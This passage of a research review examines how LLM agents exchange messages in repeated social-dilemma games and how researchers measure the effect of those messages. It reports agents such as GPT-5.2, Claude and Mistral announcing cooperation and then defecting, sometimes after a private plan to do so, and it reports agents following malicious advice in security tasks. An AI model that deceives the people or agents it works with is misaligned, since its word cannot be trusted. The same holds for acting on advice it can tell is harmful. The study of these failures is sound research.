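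In a smaller second experiment, agents could back up an apology by taking on some of the partner's penalty points. After exploiting a partner, GPT-5.5 did this in 29 of 30 trials and Gemini in 8 of 30, and both players cooperated in all of these trials. When Gemini apologized without taking on points, it still cooperated in all 22 trials, but its partner defected in 18 of them. Taking on points may have made the apology more convincing, but the agents chose when to do it, so this isn't a controlled test.

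When the other two models paid, they usually did not reach mutual cooperation. Claude paid in 14 trials, and only 3 of them led to mutual cooperation, compared with 9 of the 16 trials in which it apologized without paying. Mistral paid in all 30 trials, and one led to mutual cooperation.

Ufeoshi and colleagues also give examples of agents that didn't do what they said they would, but don't report how often this happened. In one, Claude apologized and proposed that both agents choose the cooperative option, then defected while its partner cooperated. In another, Mistral wrote "Let's cooperate next round", but both agents defected.

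Other cases look more like confusion. Claude sometimes proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing Option A, which was the option for defecting, and then chose it. Claude kept its promise if we judge by the action it named, but broke it if we judge by its stated intention to cooperate.

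## Do agents believe each other's messages, and who loses when they do?

A false announcement can mislead only an agent that acts on it, so its effect depends on how receivers respond as well as on whether senders keep their promises. Shi and colleagues' mixed groups offer evidence on how receivers respond. In these groups, one or two of the five agents ran a different model from the others. The models and games were the same as in their same-model groups.

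### What the measures miss

Shi and colleagues calculate how often one agent's final action matches what another agent announced. This match rate is a poor guide to whether the first agent believed the announcement. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played the Diner's Dilemma together, practically all of them ordered the expensive dish in every round. A lone agent's order matched the majority's announcements 23% of the time in one arrangement and 90% in another, because the majority announced "expensive" more often in the second, not because anyone ordered differently.

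The match rate can even be high when an agent doesn't believe the messages. In the El Farol Bar, Llama agents in a group of four again announced that they would go and then stayed home. A lone Claude agent that spoke last went, and so matched their announcements, about 86% of the time. If it had believed them, it would have expected a crowded bar and stayed home.

The trust ratings from 1 to 5 are a more direct measure, but agents give them after seeing the results of a round and may not act on them in the next round. The scale also combines defecting with lying, so it is unclear how to rate an agent that defects but is honest about it.

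Payoff differences show who scored higher, but not whether anyone was deceived or harmed. The lone Claude agent at the bar averaged 8.55 points and the Llama agents 0.04. But all-Llama groups averaged 0.01, so playing with Claude did not lower the Llama agents' average.

### A lone agent in the Diner's Dilemma

Payoffs are more informative in the Diner's Dilemma, because they reveal what the agents ordered. Suppose the lone agent orders the expensive dish with frequency *p* and each of the other four with frequency *q*. The average payoffs are then

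- lone agent: 3 + 5*p* − 1.2(*p* + 4*q*);
- each of the others: 3 + 5*q* − 1.2(*p* + 4*q*).

Two published averages are enough to solve for *p* and *q*. The last two columns of the table show the resulting shares of cheap (cooperative) orders.

| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent speaks | Lone agent's payoff | Others' payoff | Lone agent's cheap orders | Others' cheap orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
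| Llama | GPT-5.2 | First | 0.82 | 2.37 | 31% | 0% |
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | Last | 0.23 | 2.68 | 58% | 9% |
| Llama | Claude | First | 0.02 | 2.62 | 52% | 0% |
| Llama | Claude | Last | −0.10 | 2.67 | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | First | 4.15 | 2.60 | 66% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | Last | 6.31 | 1.82 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude | Llama | First | 5.99 | 1.95 | 11% | 92% |
| Claude | Llama | Last | 5.54 | 1.98 | 12% | 83% |

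Llama agents lost out in every case. Ordering the cheap dish lowers an agent's own score by 3.8 points and raises the other four agents' scores by 1.2 points each, whatever they order. A lone Llama agent among Claude agents could have earned 2 points per round by always ordering the expensive dish, but it ordered the cheap one about half the time and earned almost nothing.

Llama agents also lost out when they were in the majority, averaging 1.82 points when a GPT-5.2 agent joined them and spoke last, compared with 2.99 in all-Llama groups.

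### Did Llama lose because it believed the others?

Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treats the others' announcements as commitments and adjusts its order to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as non-binding. Llama therefore orders the cheap dish when the others announce it, but the others still order the expensive one.

Belief alone can't explain this, because in a social dilemma a selfish agent would order the expensive dish even if it believed the other players' messages. Llama must also have either been willing to give up points when it expected others to cooperate or misjudged the payoffs.

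The results for GPT-5.2 majorities partly fit the account. When the lone Llama agent spoke first, the GPT-5.2 agents always ordered the expensive dish and broke 79% of their announcements, so they must have announced the cheap dish 79% of the time. Together with the 52% match rate, this implies that Llama ordered the cheap dish about 39% of the time when a given GPT-5.2 agent had announced it, and almost never when that agent had announced the expensive one. Llama may have been responding to the announcements, although GPT-5.2's announcements and Llama's orders could also have both drifted toward the expensive dish over the ten rounds. But Llama didn't report believing the GPT-5.2 agents, giving them an average trust rating of 1.2 in the first five rounds and 1.8 in the last five.

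This account fits the groups with a Claude majority much less well, and Llama did worst in those groups. When Llama spoke first, the Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements. Since they always ordered the expensive dish, they had truthfully announced it 86% of the time. The same calculation implies that Llama ordered the cheap dish about 74% of the time after a given Claude agent had announced the cheap dish, and 48% of the time after that agent had announced the expensive one. False announcements may have made some difference, but about four fifths of Llama's orders for the cheap dish came after the Claude agent had truthfully announced the expensive one.

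A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish regardless of what others announce. In groups of their own, Llama agents ordered it despite announcing the expensive one, so they can't have been following each other's announcements. Llama's share of cheap orders was between 83% and 97% with one agent of another model in the group, but between 31% and 58% when Llama was alone among four. It seems to cooperate by default, but less when others defect. An agent can also keep cooperating without believing anyone, as El Mir and colleagues found some models did after a scripted agent had betrayed them.

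GPT-5.2's behavior also varied. It always ordered the expensive dish when it spoke last among Llama agents, but ordered the cheap one about two thirds of the time when it spoke first. This seems inconsistent with the idea that each model has a fixed way of treating announcements.

Shi and colleagues attribute the lower payoffs for speaking last to Llama having more announcements to be misled by. But every agent sees all the announcements before it orders, so the last speaker has more information than the others only while writing its own announcement. The fall in payoff among Claude agents, from 0.02 to −0.10, is small enough to be chance. The fall among GPT-5.2 agents, from 0.82 to 0.23, is larger and remains unexplained.

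With two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents, the published result reverses, and the Llama agents earn 4.38 points while the GPT-5.2 agents earn 1.53. This may be a labeling error. In the fishing game, a lone GPT-5.2 agent among Llama agents broke 62% or 95% of its announcements, depending on its position, while the Llama agents broke 15% to 18%. With two GPT-5.2 agents, the published rates are 16% for GPT-5.2 and 92% for Llama, about what swapped labels would produce. Other results for groups with two minority agents show similar reversals, so the results for these groups are weak evidence either way.

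### More honesty, same payoff

None of the Claude and GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in the Diner's Dilemma, so the payoff was 2.00 throughout and they did not exploit each other. In the first round, about 90% of them announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Shi and colleagues report that by the fourth round both models truthfully announced the expensive dish, and that trust rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0.

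This description can't apply to every mix of the two models. If promise-breaking had stopped by the fourth round, the ten-round average could be at most 30%. The averages were between 10% and 28% with one GPT-5.2 agent among four Claude agents, but between 44% and 76% with one Claude agent among four GPT-5.2 agents. In the second mix, many agents must have kept making false announcements. The payoff was still 2.00, and the announcements made no difference to what anyone ate, whether they were honest or not.

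Accurate announcements don't guarantee cooperation, but they are useful in a coordination game such as the Weakest Link. GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.62 points in that game when they played only with each other. A lone GPT-5.2 agent among four Claude agents averaged 3.79 when it spoke first and 4.76 when it spoke last. Its effort matched the Claude agents' announcements at least 99% of the time. It may have been copying the effort it saw in earlier rounds rather than relying on the announcements, but either way it did well by acting as if they were true.

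### Where one model gains at another's expense

Shi and colleagues conclude that large payoff gaps are mostly confined to the Diner's Dilemma. They report a maximum gap of 0.45 points in the public goods game and gaps below 0.40 in the Weakest Link, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the El Farol Bar. But their detailed results show gaps of up to 0.62 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, 1.85 in the fishing game and 8.51 in the El Farol Bar.

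The conclusion is better supported as a claim about harm. The largest gap in the fishing game arose when a GPT-5.2 agent spoke last among four Llama agents and averaged 3.83 fish, compared with their 1.98. Llama agents average 2.05 when they play only with each other, well below the sustainable limit of 3, so GPT-5.2 mostly took fish they would have left in the lake, much as it used an opportunity they had missed in the bar game. Mixing models did the most harm in the Diner's Dilemma, where every expensive order adds to the other diners' bills.

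### Discounting an interested sender's advice

An experimenter can test whether models believe a message by varying the sender's motive and seeing whether the receiver adjusts. Several recent experiments do something like this with advice or information instead of announced actions.

A receiver who knows a sender's bias may be able to correct for it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as senders in Crawford and Sobel's game. The sender sees a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to guess it exactly, while the sender wants the guess to be too high by a known amount. If that amount is 0.12, theory predicts that the sender can credibly reveal at most whether the number is above or below 0.26. The models instead tended to state the true number plus their bias, for example 0.62 when the number was 0.50. A receiver who takes this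 at face value guesses exactly what the sender wants, but could recover the true number by subtracting the bias. The receiver in the experiment was a statistical program fitted to the messages, so the results don't show whether a model would make this correction.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested how models respond to information from another player. In their first experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. They then saw a number from another player, who had an easier version of the task, and could revise their estimate. Sometimes they were told that the number was the other player's advice, and sometimes that they had secretly seen the player's actual answer. Both models moved less toward advice than toward answers seen in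 secret, and they moved more when the players' rewards were cooperative than when they were competitive.

In the second experiment, models judged a product or treatment after someone had recommended it, across 16 combinations of how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker was paid for the recommendation. Wu and colleagues compared the answers with a formula in which the speaker weighs the listener's benefit by *λ* and their own by 1 − *λ*, so a listener should discount well-paid strangers most. The correlation with the formula was above 0.78 for conventional models and between 0.32 and 0.72 for reasoning models. This suggests that models mostly discounted the right speakers more, but they could still have trusted all of them too much.

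The skill carried over poorly to real advertising. When models judged products from 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos, the correlation fell below 0.2. Prompting them to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives improved the correlation substantially.

Receivers can also be too suspicious. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) introduced a game in which one model describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and another estimates the true facts, some of which it can pay to check. They replayed one pairing, Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, with no checks and no cost for making claims, which made the game cheap talk. The sender invented and exaggerated more. The receiver doubted more of what it read, including true claims, and its estimates were less accurate than when it could check.

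Newer models in more realistic tasks made the opposite mistake and often followed bad advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on finding a safe download, choosing among online listings and picking a code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 sent them suggestions at each step, and they did not know whether it was trying to help or mislead them. Their average success rate was about 71% without advice, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with malicious advice. The study used only 24 tasks, but the drop with malicious advice is large.

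Some reliance on the advice was reasonable because the agents had no information about the adviser's motives. At these success rates, accepting advice raises average success if at least 67% of advisers are helpful. But when Robinson and colleagues asked the agents to rate each suggested action before taking it, the agents rated helpful suggestions as beneficial on average and malicious ones as harmful. They could often tell that advice was bad, yet they still followed it when they weren't asked to rate it. When a program used these ratings to decide when to ignore the adviser, agents given malicious advice succeeded about as often as agents given no advice.

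## What else changes when a message stage is added?

When Madmoun and Lahlou added a message stage to their four-player Stag Hunt, cooperation in mixed groups rose from 0% to 96.7%. The agents that could send messages also read different instructions, went through an extra round of reasoning and saw their own words again before choosing. The 96.7-point increase is therefore the combined effect of the messages and these other changes.

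Suppose a model cooperates in 40% of rounds without messages. Adding the new instructions would raise this to 60%, having the model also write a message would raise it to 70%, and letting it also read what its partner wrote would raise it to 80%. The measured gain is 40 points, but only 10 come from the message content. The other changes can also hide an effect. If the new instructions made agents suspicious and lowered cooperation by 15 points, message content that raised it by 15 points would appear to have no effect. The effects also may not be additive, since a partner's promise might affect only an agent whose instructions mention coordination.

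As noted earlier, GovSim's discussions begin with a report of every agent's catch, and Shi and colleagues' planning questions may invite deception. The other changes, described below, are more general.

### Different instructions

Madmoun and Lahlou print the prompts for both versions of their Stag Hunt, which differ in several ways.

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per round | One | Two: one for the word, one for the action |
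| Stated length | 10 rounds | Not stated |
| Label for hunting hares | "safe, low-risk" | The same in the action prompt, absent from the message prompt |
| Stated goal | Maximize own score | The same, plus sending a word that will "help you coordinate with others" |
| What to consider before acting | History, "the risk of coordination failure", the possible reward and the others' likely choices | Whether the words signal cooperation, and "Is it a trick?" |

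Only the agents without messages are told to think about coordination failure, and only those with messages are given coordination as a goal. Both differences probably make the measured gain larger. The question about a trick probably makes it smaller, and so does the stated length, if it has any effect. Expecting ten rounds gives an agent a reason to try for the stag, because a failed attempt loses it 3 points while success can earn it 7 extra points in every later round. The "safe" label can't explain much, because agents read it just before acting in both versions.

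The wording is unlikely to account for the whole rise. Paired groups read the same prompt without messages and cooperated 52.2% of the time, so the prompt doesn't prevent groups from hunting the stag. But a small change in confidence can change what a whole group does in this game, and it isn't possible to tell from the published comparison how much of the rise came from the instructions.

The instructions in Lorè and colleagues' games differ even more in length. The part of the system prompt that describes the round has about 20 words without messages and about 280 with them. The longer version includes a warning that the partner may not follow through and an instruction to evaluate messages critically. If these additions have any effect, they probably make agents more cautious, so the measured gain would understate the effect of the messages.

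### Extra reasoning

A message stage often gives the model another chance to reason. Before choosing a word, each of Madmoun and Lahlou's agents has to think about which one would best convince the others to coordinate.

Reasoning can change a model's choice even when no messages are exchanged. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a single round of a four-player public goods game. It cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. Five or six steps produced most of the drop. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found a larger effect in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Qwen3-8B always cooperated under the standard prompt, and an instruction to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage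 points.

Reasoning reduced cooperation in both cases, so in a social dilemma it could hide a benefit of messages. But reasoning about how to persuade others to coordinate may not have the same effect as reasoning about how to score the most points.

Earlier reasoning can influence the action only if some trace of it reaches the next call to the model. Madmoun and Lahlou's action prompt includes the four broadcast words but not the reasoning behind them, so that reasoning could affect the action only through the words. Shi and colleagues show each agent its private plan again, so its earlier reasoning can affect the action more directly.

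### The agent's own words

A language model continues the text already in its context. If an agent has just written that both sides should do well, cooperating fits that sentence better than defecting. An agent's own message can therefore steer its next action, an effect known as self-anchoring. In Madmoun and Lahlou's game, the action prompt lists all four words, including the agent's own. An agent that wrote "stag" sees the word again just before choosing, and it might hunt the stag even if it ignored the other three words.

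Self-anchoring and trust between agents look the same in the cooperation rate, but self-anchoring doesn't require a partner, so a private note might work as well as a message. Self-anchoring would also act like the penalty *k* for breaking one's word, discouraging a model from breaking a promise even if it puts no value on honesty or on its partner's score.

Lorè and colleagues mention self-anchoring as one possible reason Granite played much more steadily with messages. However, agents don't always follow their own announcements. GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly all of theirs in the Diner's Dilemma, but their context also contained a private plan to break them.

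### More text of any kind

The probability of each action depends on the whole prompt, including details unrelated to the game. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such details in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a model, with no message stage. They gave agents the same strategic persona in different formats, described the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, and presented the history in tabular or narrative form. They ran each version 30 times. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

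| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Presentation of the history | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

*\* Not statistically significant.*

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain version of the persona and 23.0% with a more descriptive one. That gap is larger than any gain Lorè and colleagues found from messages in their Prisoner's Dilemma.

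Repeated play between agents can magnify such effects, because each action becomes part of the other agent's history. Against four fixed strategies, such as always defecting, the same change of persona format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of only 27.1 points. Claude and Gemini were also more sensitive to the format when playing a copy of themselves, while DeepSeek was slightly less so. A message stage that has only a small effect on each decision might therefore produce a large difference over ten rounds.

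Most superficial changes to a prompt have little effect. Bin Tareaf tested 12 open-weight models and found that presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the prompt's content, such as the persona or an instruction to reason, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. But one superficial change, listing the two actions in the opposite order, lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points and Llama-3.1's by 40. A message stage changes both content and format, so there is little reason to assume its side effects are small.

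Lorè and Heydari reran their experiment with a prompt that was reworded but kept the same meaning. In the story about chief executives, Qwen's average cooperation without messages typically strayed from a smooth curve by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewording the prompt cut this to 0.13, and adding messages to the original prompt cut it to less than 0.01. Rewording alone therefore improved steadiness by about 70% as much as adding messages did. However, it made Gemma less steady in four of the six stories. In the story about colleagues, adding messages to the reworded prompt made Gemma significantly less steady still, which had not happened with the original prompt.

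### Speaking in turn

If agents announce one after another, the later ones know more when they write their messages. In the El Farol Bar, for example, an agent that has heard two of the other four say they are going can use that to decide to stay home before it makes its own announcement, which it couldn't do if all five announced at once. The gain from messaging then depends on the speaking order as well as the messages.

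Taking turns can help even when agents say nothing, as it did for most models in the Dining Philosophers game. If a study compares silent, simultaneous play with announcements made in turn, the two conditions therefore differ in both communication and turn-taking. Lorè and colleagues avoid this problem because their agents write simultaneously.

### A baseline that alternates

The size of a gain also depends on how agents behave without messages. In Lorè and colleagues' games without messages, Qwen changed its action in 94.4% of transitions between rounds and Granite in 91.7%. Most agents switched at every opportunity (91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents).

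In Harmony, where A is always the better choice, both Qwen agents alternated between A and B throughout in 591 of 600 games. In 73% of those games they alternated in step, both choosing A in one round and both choosing B in the next. The agents weren't taking turns at the better payoff, and they weren't copying each other's last move. Two agents that copy each other keep repeating the same action if they start with the same one and trade actions every round if they start with different ones, so they never alternate in step.

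Random sampling doesn't explain the alternation either. Lorè and Heydari repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma at temperature zero. In the runs without messages, the stability figures for five of six stories with Qwen, and all six with Granite, match the pattern of both players switching moves together every round.

A more likely cause is the way the agents see their history. Before each choice, the prompt reports the previous round in the form "You chose A, they chose B" and asks for a single letter. The software also keeps the whole conversation, so without messages the model's own past replies form a string of single letters. A model that tends not to repeat its last answer would then alternate regardless of the payoffs. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) found a similar habit when they asked models to simulate coin flips. The models alternated too often and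 avoided long runs, often more than people do.

With a message stage, the model writes a sentence between one letter and the next, which breaks up the string of letters. If this interruption stops the alternation, almost any sentence might have the same effect, and the benefit of messaging would look large because the baseline was so unusual. Switching rates fell by 83.2 percentage points for Qwen and 73.5 for Granite, compared with 14.5 for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon. Qwen and Granite account for 87% of the average fall.

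Changing how agents see past rounds would test this explanation. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) distinguishes between giving an agent the full chat, including its own earlier replies, and a summary of past rounds, usually in a table. A summary would keep the information but remove the string of replies. Lorè and colleagues didn't try this, and they note that it would be needed to distinguish a habit of not repeating answers from strategic instability. Ye and colleagues found only small or uncertain effects when they changed how history was presented, but they tested other models and didn't compare a summary with a full chat.

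Breaking the alternation wouldn't by itself explain why agents settled on A instead of B. The friendly tone of the messages may have favored A, but so may the prompt, which always listed A first. Because A was also the cooperative action in all four games, a preference for the first option would look like cooperation. Such a preference would also fit the similar rise in A across all four games, including Snowdrift, where self-interested players should split between A and B. Lorè and colleagues didn't swap the labels or the order, so their results can't rule it out.

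### Textbook answers

Models' training data probably includes many accounts of the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, including claims that talking helps players cooperate. An agent that recognizes the experiment might produce the expected result without responding to its partner's message. Madmoun and Lahlou's prompts make recognition easy by naming the Stag Hunt and calling the broadcast word "cheap talk". Lorè and Heydari left out the game's name to discourage recall, but a model could still recognize the payoffs.

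Madmoun and Lahlou found signs of textbook reasoning in their public goods game. They classified 83% of the reasoning as generic or role-play in one version, where agents had received only bland advice from earlier games. In another version, a Mixtral agent contributed half its tokens in the first round because this "should encourage others to contribute".

Good play in a famous game is therefore weak evidence of strategic reasoning. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) makes this point and trains models on newly generated payoffs that they can't have memorized. Bin Tareaf instead altered the payoffs of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Standard theory predicts last-round defection in the original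 game, but not in this version.

Some evidence also counts against recall as a general explanation. Bin Tareaf found that whether a model could name a game didn't predict how it behaved. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) argue that models reason in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, and they give three reasons: the models face new situations, play in distinct styles despite presumably being trained on the same literature, and explain how they adapt to opponents. The differences in style are the weakest of these reasons, since models could also differ in what they recall. Even a model that reasons well about its opponent could have learned from a textbook to expect communication to help.

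### Fewer independent observations than choices

Recording many choices can also make a gain look more certain than it is. Agents in the same group respond to each other, so their choices tend to be similar. If one agent's defection leads the other three to defect, the four choices are closer to one observation than to four.

Suppose a researcher runs 20 groups and records 20 choices in each, as El Mir and colleagues did with four agents over five rounds. Let *m* be the number of choices per group and *ρ* the correlation between two choices in the same group. The variance of the average cooperation rate is then larger than it would be for independent choices by a factor of

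1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

If *ρ* is 0.8, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.8 = 16.2, and the 400 choices carry about as much information as 25 independent ones (400/16.2). With a cooperation rate near 50%, the margin of error is about ±20 percentage points instead of ±5. A 20-point gain between two experiments of this size would look highly significant if the researcher treated every choice as independent, but it could easily be due to chance.

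Longer games add little information. With 100 choices per group and the same correlation, the 2,000 choices still provide only about as much information as 25 independent choices. Doubling the number of groups doubles the information. The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, but most of Madmoun and Lahlou's groups without messages seem to have either succeeded in every round or failed in every round, which implies a high correlation.

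Researchers can deal with this by treating the whole game as the unit of analysis. Lorè and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling complete pairs of agents, and Ye and colleagues count each run once. Neither method makes a few models representative of all models. Average cooperation in Bin Tareaf's standard Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 0% to 100% across the 12 models, so researchers would learn little about the others by running more games with any one of them.

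Repeating a game at temperature zero makes the problem more extreme, because the runs are nearly or exactly identical. Lorè and Heydari ran 100 games at this setting for each combination of model, story and message condition. For Qwen in the neutral story, the estimated improvement in steadiness was 0.5236, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5236 to 0.5236. The interval has no width because resampling identical games gives the same result every time. Lorè and Heydari acknowledge that ordinary statistical inference doesn't apply here, but they still mark 13 of the 24 differences as significant.

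Such a result reliably shows what a model does with one exact prompt, but not whether it would do the same with a slightly different one. Researchers can test that by varying the wording, the payoffs or the order of the options, but not by repeating the same run. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) also used temperature zero in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, but they had three models play many different two-player games, so their evidence doesn't depend on repeating one game.

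## Which controls isolate the message, and what do they show?

Suppose researchers run the same game in four versions and get these invented cooperation rates:

| Version | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| No message | 40% |
| Extra private reasoning, no message | 52% |
| Extra reasoning and a dummy message | 58% |
| Extra reasoning and a real message | 70% |

Messages raised cooperation by 30 percentage points in total, but only 12 of those points came from their content, as measured by the difference between the real message and the dummy message.

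This subtraction works only if the dummy message itself doesn't affect cooperation. If agents treated irrelevant text from a partner as suspicious and cooperated only 50% of the time after receiving it, the same real message would appear to raise cooperation by 20 percentage points.

Isolating the content effect also takes many more games. If each game gives one yes-or-no result, researchers need about 40 games per version for an 80% chance of detecting the 30-point gain, and about 250 per version for the same chance of detecting the 12-point content effect.

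### Seven versions of the same prompt

The most detailed controls come from Lorè and colleagues, who replayed decisions from finished games. They took 20 games with messages for each combination of model, game and story, for a total of 38,400 decisions. For each decision, they kept the earlier history of the game unchanged and rebuilt the prompt in seven versions that differed only in the current message and its apparent author. They read the probabilities that the model assigned to A and B in each version.

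Their measure is expected switching, the chance that an agent's choices in two successive rounds would differ. If the agent plays A with probability *p* in one round and *q* in the next, and the draws are independent, expected switching is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.

Adding and subtracting *p*² and *q*², then regrouping, gives

(*q* − *p*)² + [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)].

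The squared term is drift, which is large when the agent's preference changes between rounds. The bracketed term is uncertainty, which is large when the agent is undecided within each round. An agent that always picks at random has expected switching of 0.5, all of it from uncertainty. An agent that is certain of A in one round and certain of B in the next has expected switching of 1, all of it from drift. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, expected switching is 0.42, of which 0.09 is drift and 0.33 is uncertainty.

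The table shows, in percentage points, how much each version reduced expected switching compared with deleting the message. Negative numbers mean that expected switching increased.

| What the prompt showed | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
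| Agent's own message | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Dummy text, labeled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Dummy text, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

In Qwen, the real message did 21.1 points better than dummy text in the partner's format, but only 5.6 points better than dummy text labeled as unrelated. The estimated benefit of the partner's words therefore depends heavily on the choice of dummy text. More than a third of the 21.1-point gap exists because the dummy text in the partner's format made play less steady than no message at all. A partner who answers with "Seven is odd" may seem confused or unwilling to cooperate.

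In three of the four models, the latest message steadied play no more than a few sentences of dummy text labeled as unrelated. The two did about equally well in Falcon, neither made much difference in Gemma, and the dummy text did better in Granite.

An experiment that measured cooperation itself also suggests that meaningless messages can affect it. *When Numbers Start Talking* compares messages the agents wrote, in natural language or numbers, with random number sequences the researchers inserted. In one comparison, random sequences lowered cooperation even between two agents prompted to be cooperative, which otherwise cooperated at least 85% of the time. Real messages may therefore produce more cooperation than random numbers but no more than silence.

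### Who seems to be speaking

The versions with swapped authorship separate a message's true author from its apparent author. For Qwen, only the apparent author mattered. Qwen's own words steadied it by 13.1 points when they appeared to come from the partner, almost exactly as much as the partner's real words did. The partner's words steadied it by only 4.4 points when they appeared to be Qwen's own.

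Seeing its own message affected Qwen much less than seeing one from its partner, which is evidence against self-anchoring as the main immediate effect. But the results also suggest that the partner's messages gave Qwen little information about the partner's particular plans. If they had, replacing the partner's message with Qwen's own should have made a difference. However, both agents were copies of the same model and probably wrote similar messages, so the swap may have changed little of what Qwen read.

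In Qwen, dummy text labeled as unrelated produced about three quarters of the real message's reduction in uncertainty (6.4 versus 8.7 points) but less than a quarter of its reduction in drift (1.0 versus 4.2 points). Almost any text seems to reduce Qwen's uncertainty within a round, while a partner's message also helps keep its preference stable from one round to the next.

These effects are much smaller than the difference between whole games with and without messages. Qwen's actual switching rate was 83.2 points lower in games with messages, but deleting the current message in a replay raised its expected switching rate by only 12.9 points. Granite's actual rate was 73.5 points lower with messages, and deleting the current message raised its expected rate by about zero. Lorè and colleagues suggest that Granite's steadiness depends on earlier messages, accumulated history, self-anchoring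 or some combination of these.

The replays can't distinguish between those explanations because every version keeps the long instructions about messaging and the messages from earlier rounds. The replays also start from games that were already steady, and a record of repeated A choices may keep an agent playing A whatever the latest message says.

Nor do the replays measure cooperation, so Qwen's 21.1 points can't take the place of the 12-point content effect in the opening example.

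### When words conflict with the partner's last move

A follow-up experiment gives cleaner evidence that models respond to a message's content. Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's message with either a cooperative sentence ("I intend to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome this round.") or a selfish one ("I intend to prioritize my own highest possible score this round."). The two sentences have the same format and similar lengths, so extra text can't explain a difference in how models respond to them. They also rewrote the previous result so that the agent had played A and its partner had played either A or B.

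The table shows how expected switching changed, in percentage points, when the message was selfish instead of cooperative.

| Model | Partner had played A | Partner had played B | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +3.2 | −3.6 | 3.4 |
| Falcon | +39.8 | −0.8 | 20.3 |
| Gemma | +11.9 | −24.3 | 18.1 |
| Granite | +19.9 | −12.7 | 16.3 |

After the partner had played A, the selfish message made all four models less steady. After the partner had played B, it made Gemma and Granite much steadier than the cooperative message did. Plausibly, these two models became less steady when the partner's message didn't fit its last move. For Qwen, averaging over the two histories would give an effect of almost zero and hide its response.

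In the dummy-message test, irrelevant text steadied Falcon as much as its partner's real messages did. But a selfish sentence from a partner that had just played A raised Falcon's expected switching by almost 40 points. A model can therefore be sensitive to content even if the messages it usually receives have no more effect than dummy messages.

The models may have been reacting more to the tone of the sentences than to what they implied. In Harmony, a player gets its highest possible score, 5 points, when both play A, and this is also the mutually beneficial outcome, so both sentences imply playing A. But the interaction between message and history was about as strong in Harmony as in the other games for Falcon and Granite (19.5 and 17.8 points), and it was still 13.7 points for Gemma.

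### Removing part of the model's internal response

Lorè and colleagues also looked for the effect of messages inside Qwen and Falcon. A language model processes a prompt in successive layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. For every second layer, the researchers averaged these lists over prompts with the cooperative sentence and over prompts with the selfish one. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction *d*. They then played new ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas and removed that direction from the list *h* whenever an agent chose an action:

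*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*.

They left the writing of messages unchanged. Removing the direction from any layer up to the 18th caused no significant rise in switching. Removing it at layer 22 raised Qwen's switching rate from 6% to 70%, and removing it at layer 20 raised Falcon's by 58 percentage points. Qwen still chose confidently in each round but kept changing its choice, much as it had in games without messages.

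The researchers compared the learned direction with a random one of equal length when adding directions to the model's activations, but not when removing them. The rise in switching after removal might therefore show only that late layers are easily disrupted. Removing a random direction would still be a fairly weak control, because among thousands of dimensions it would usually overlap little with anything the model uses. Removing a direction built from two other kinds of sentence would be a harder test.

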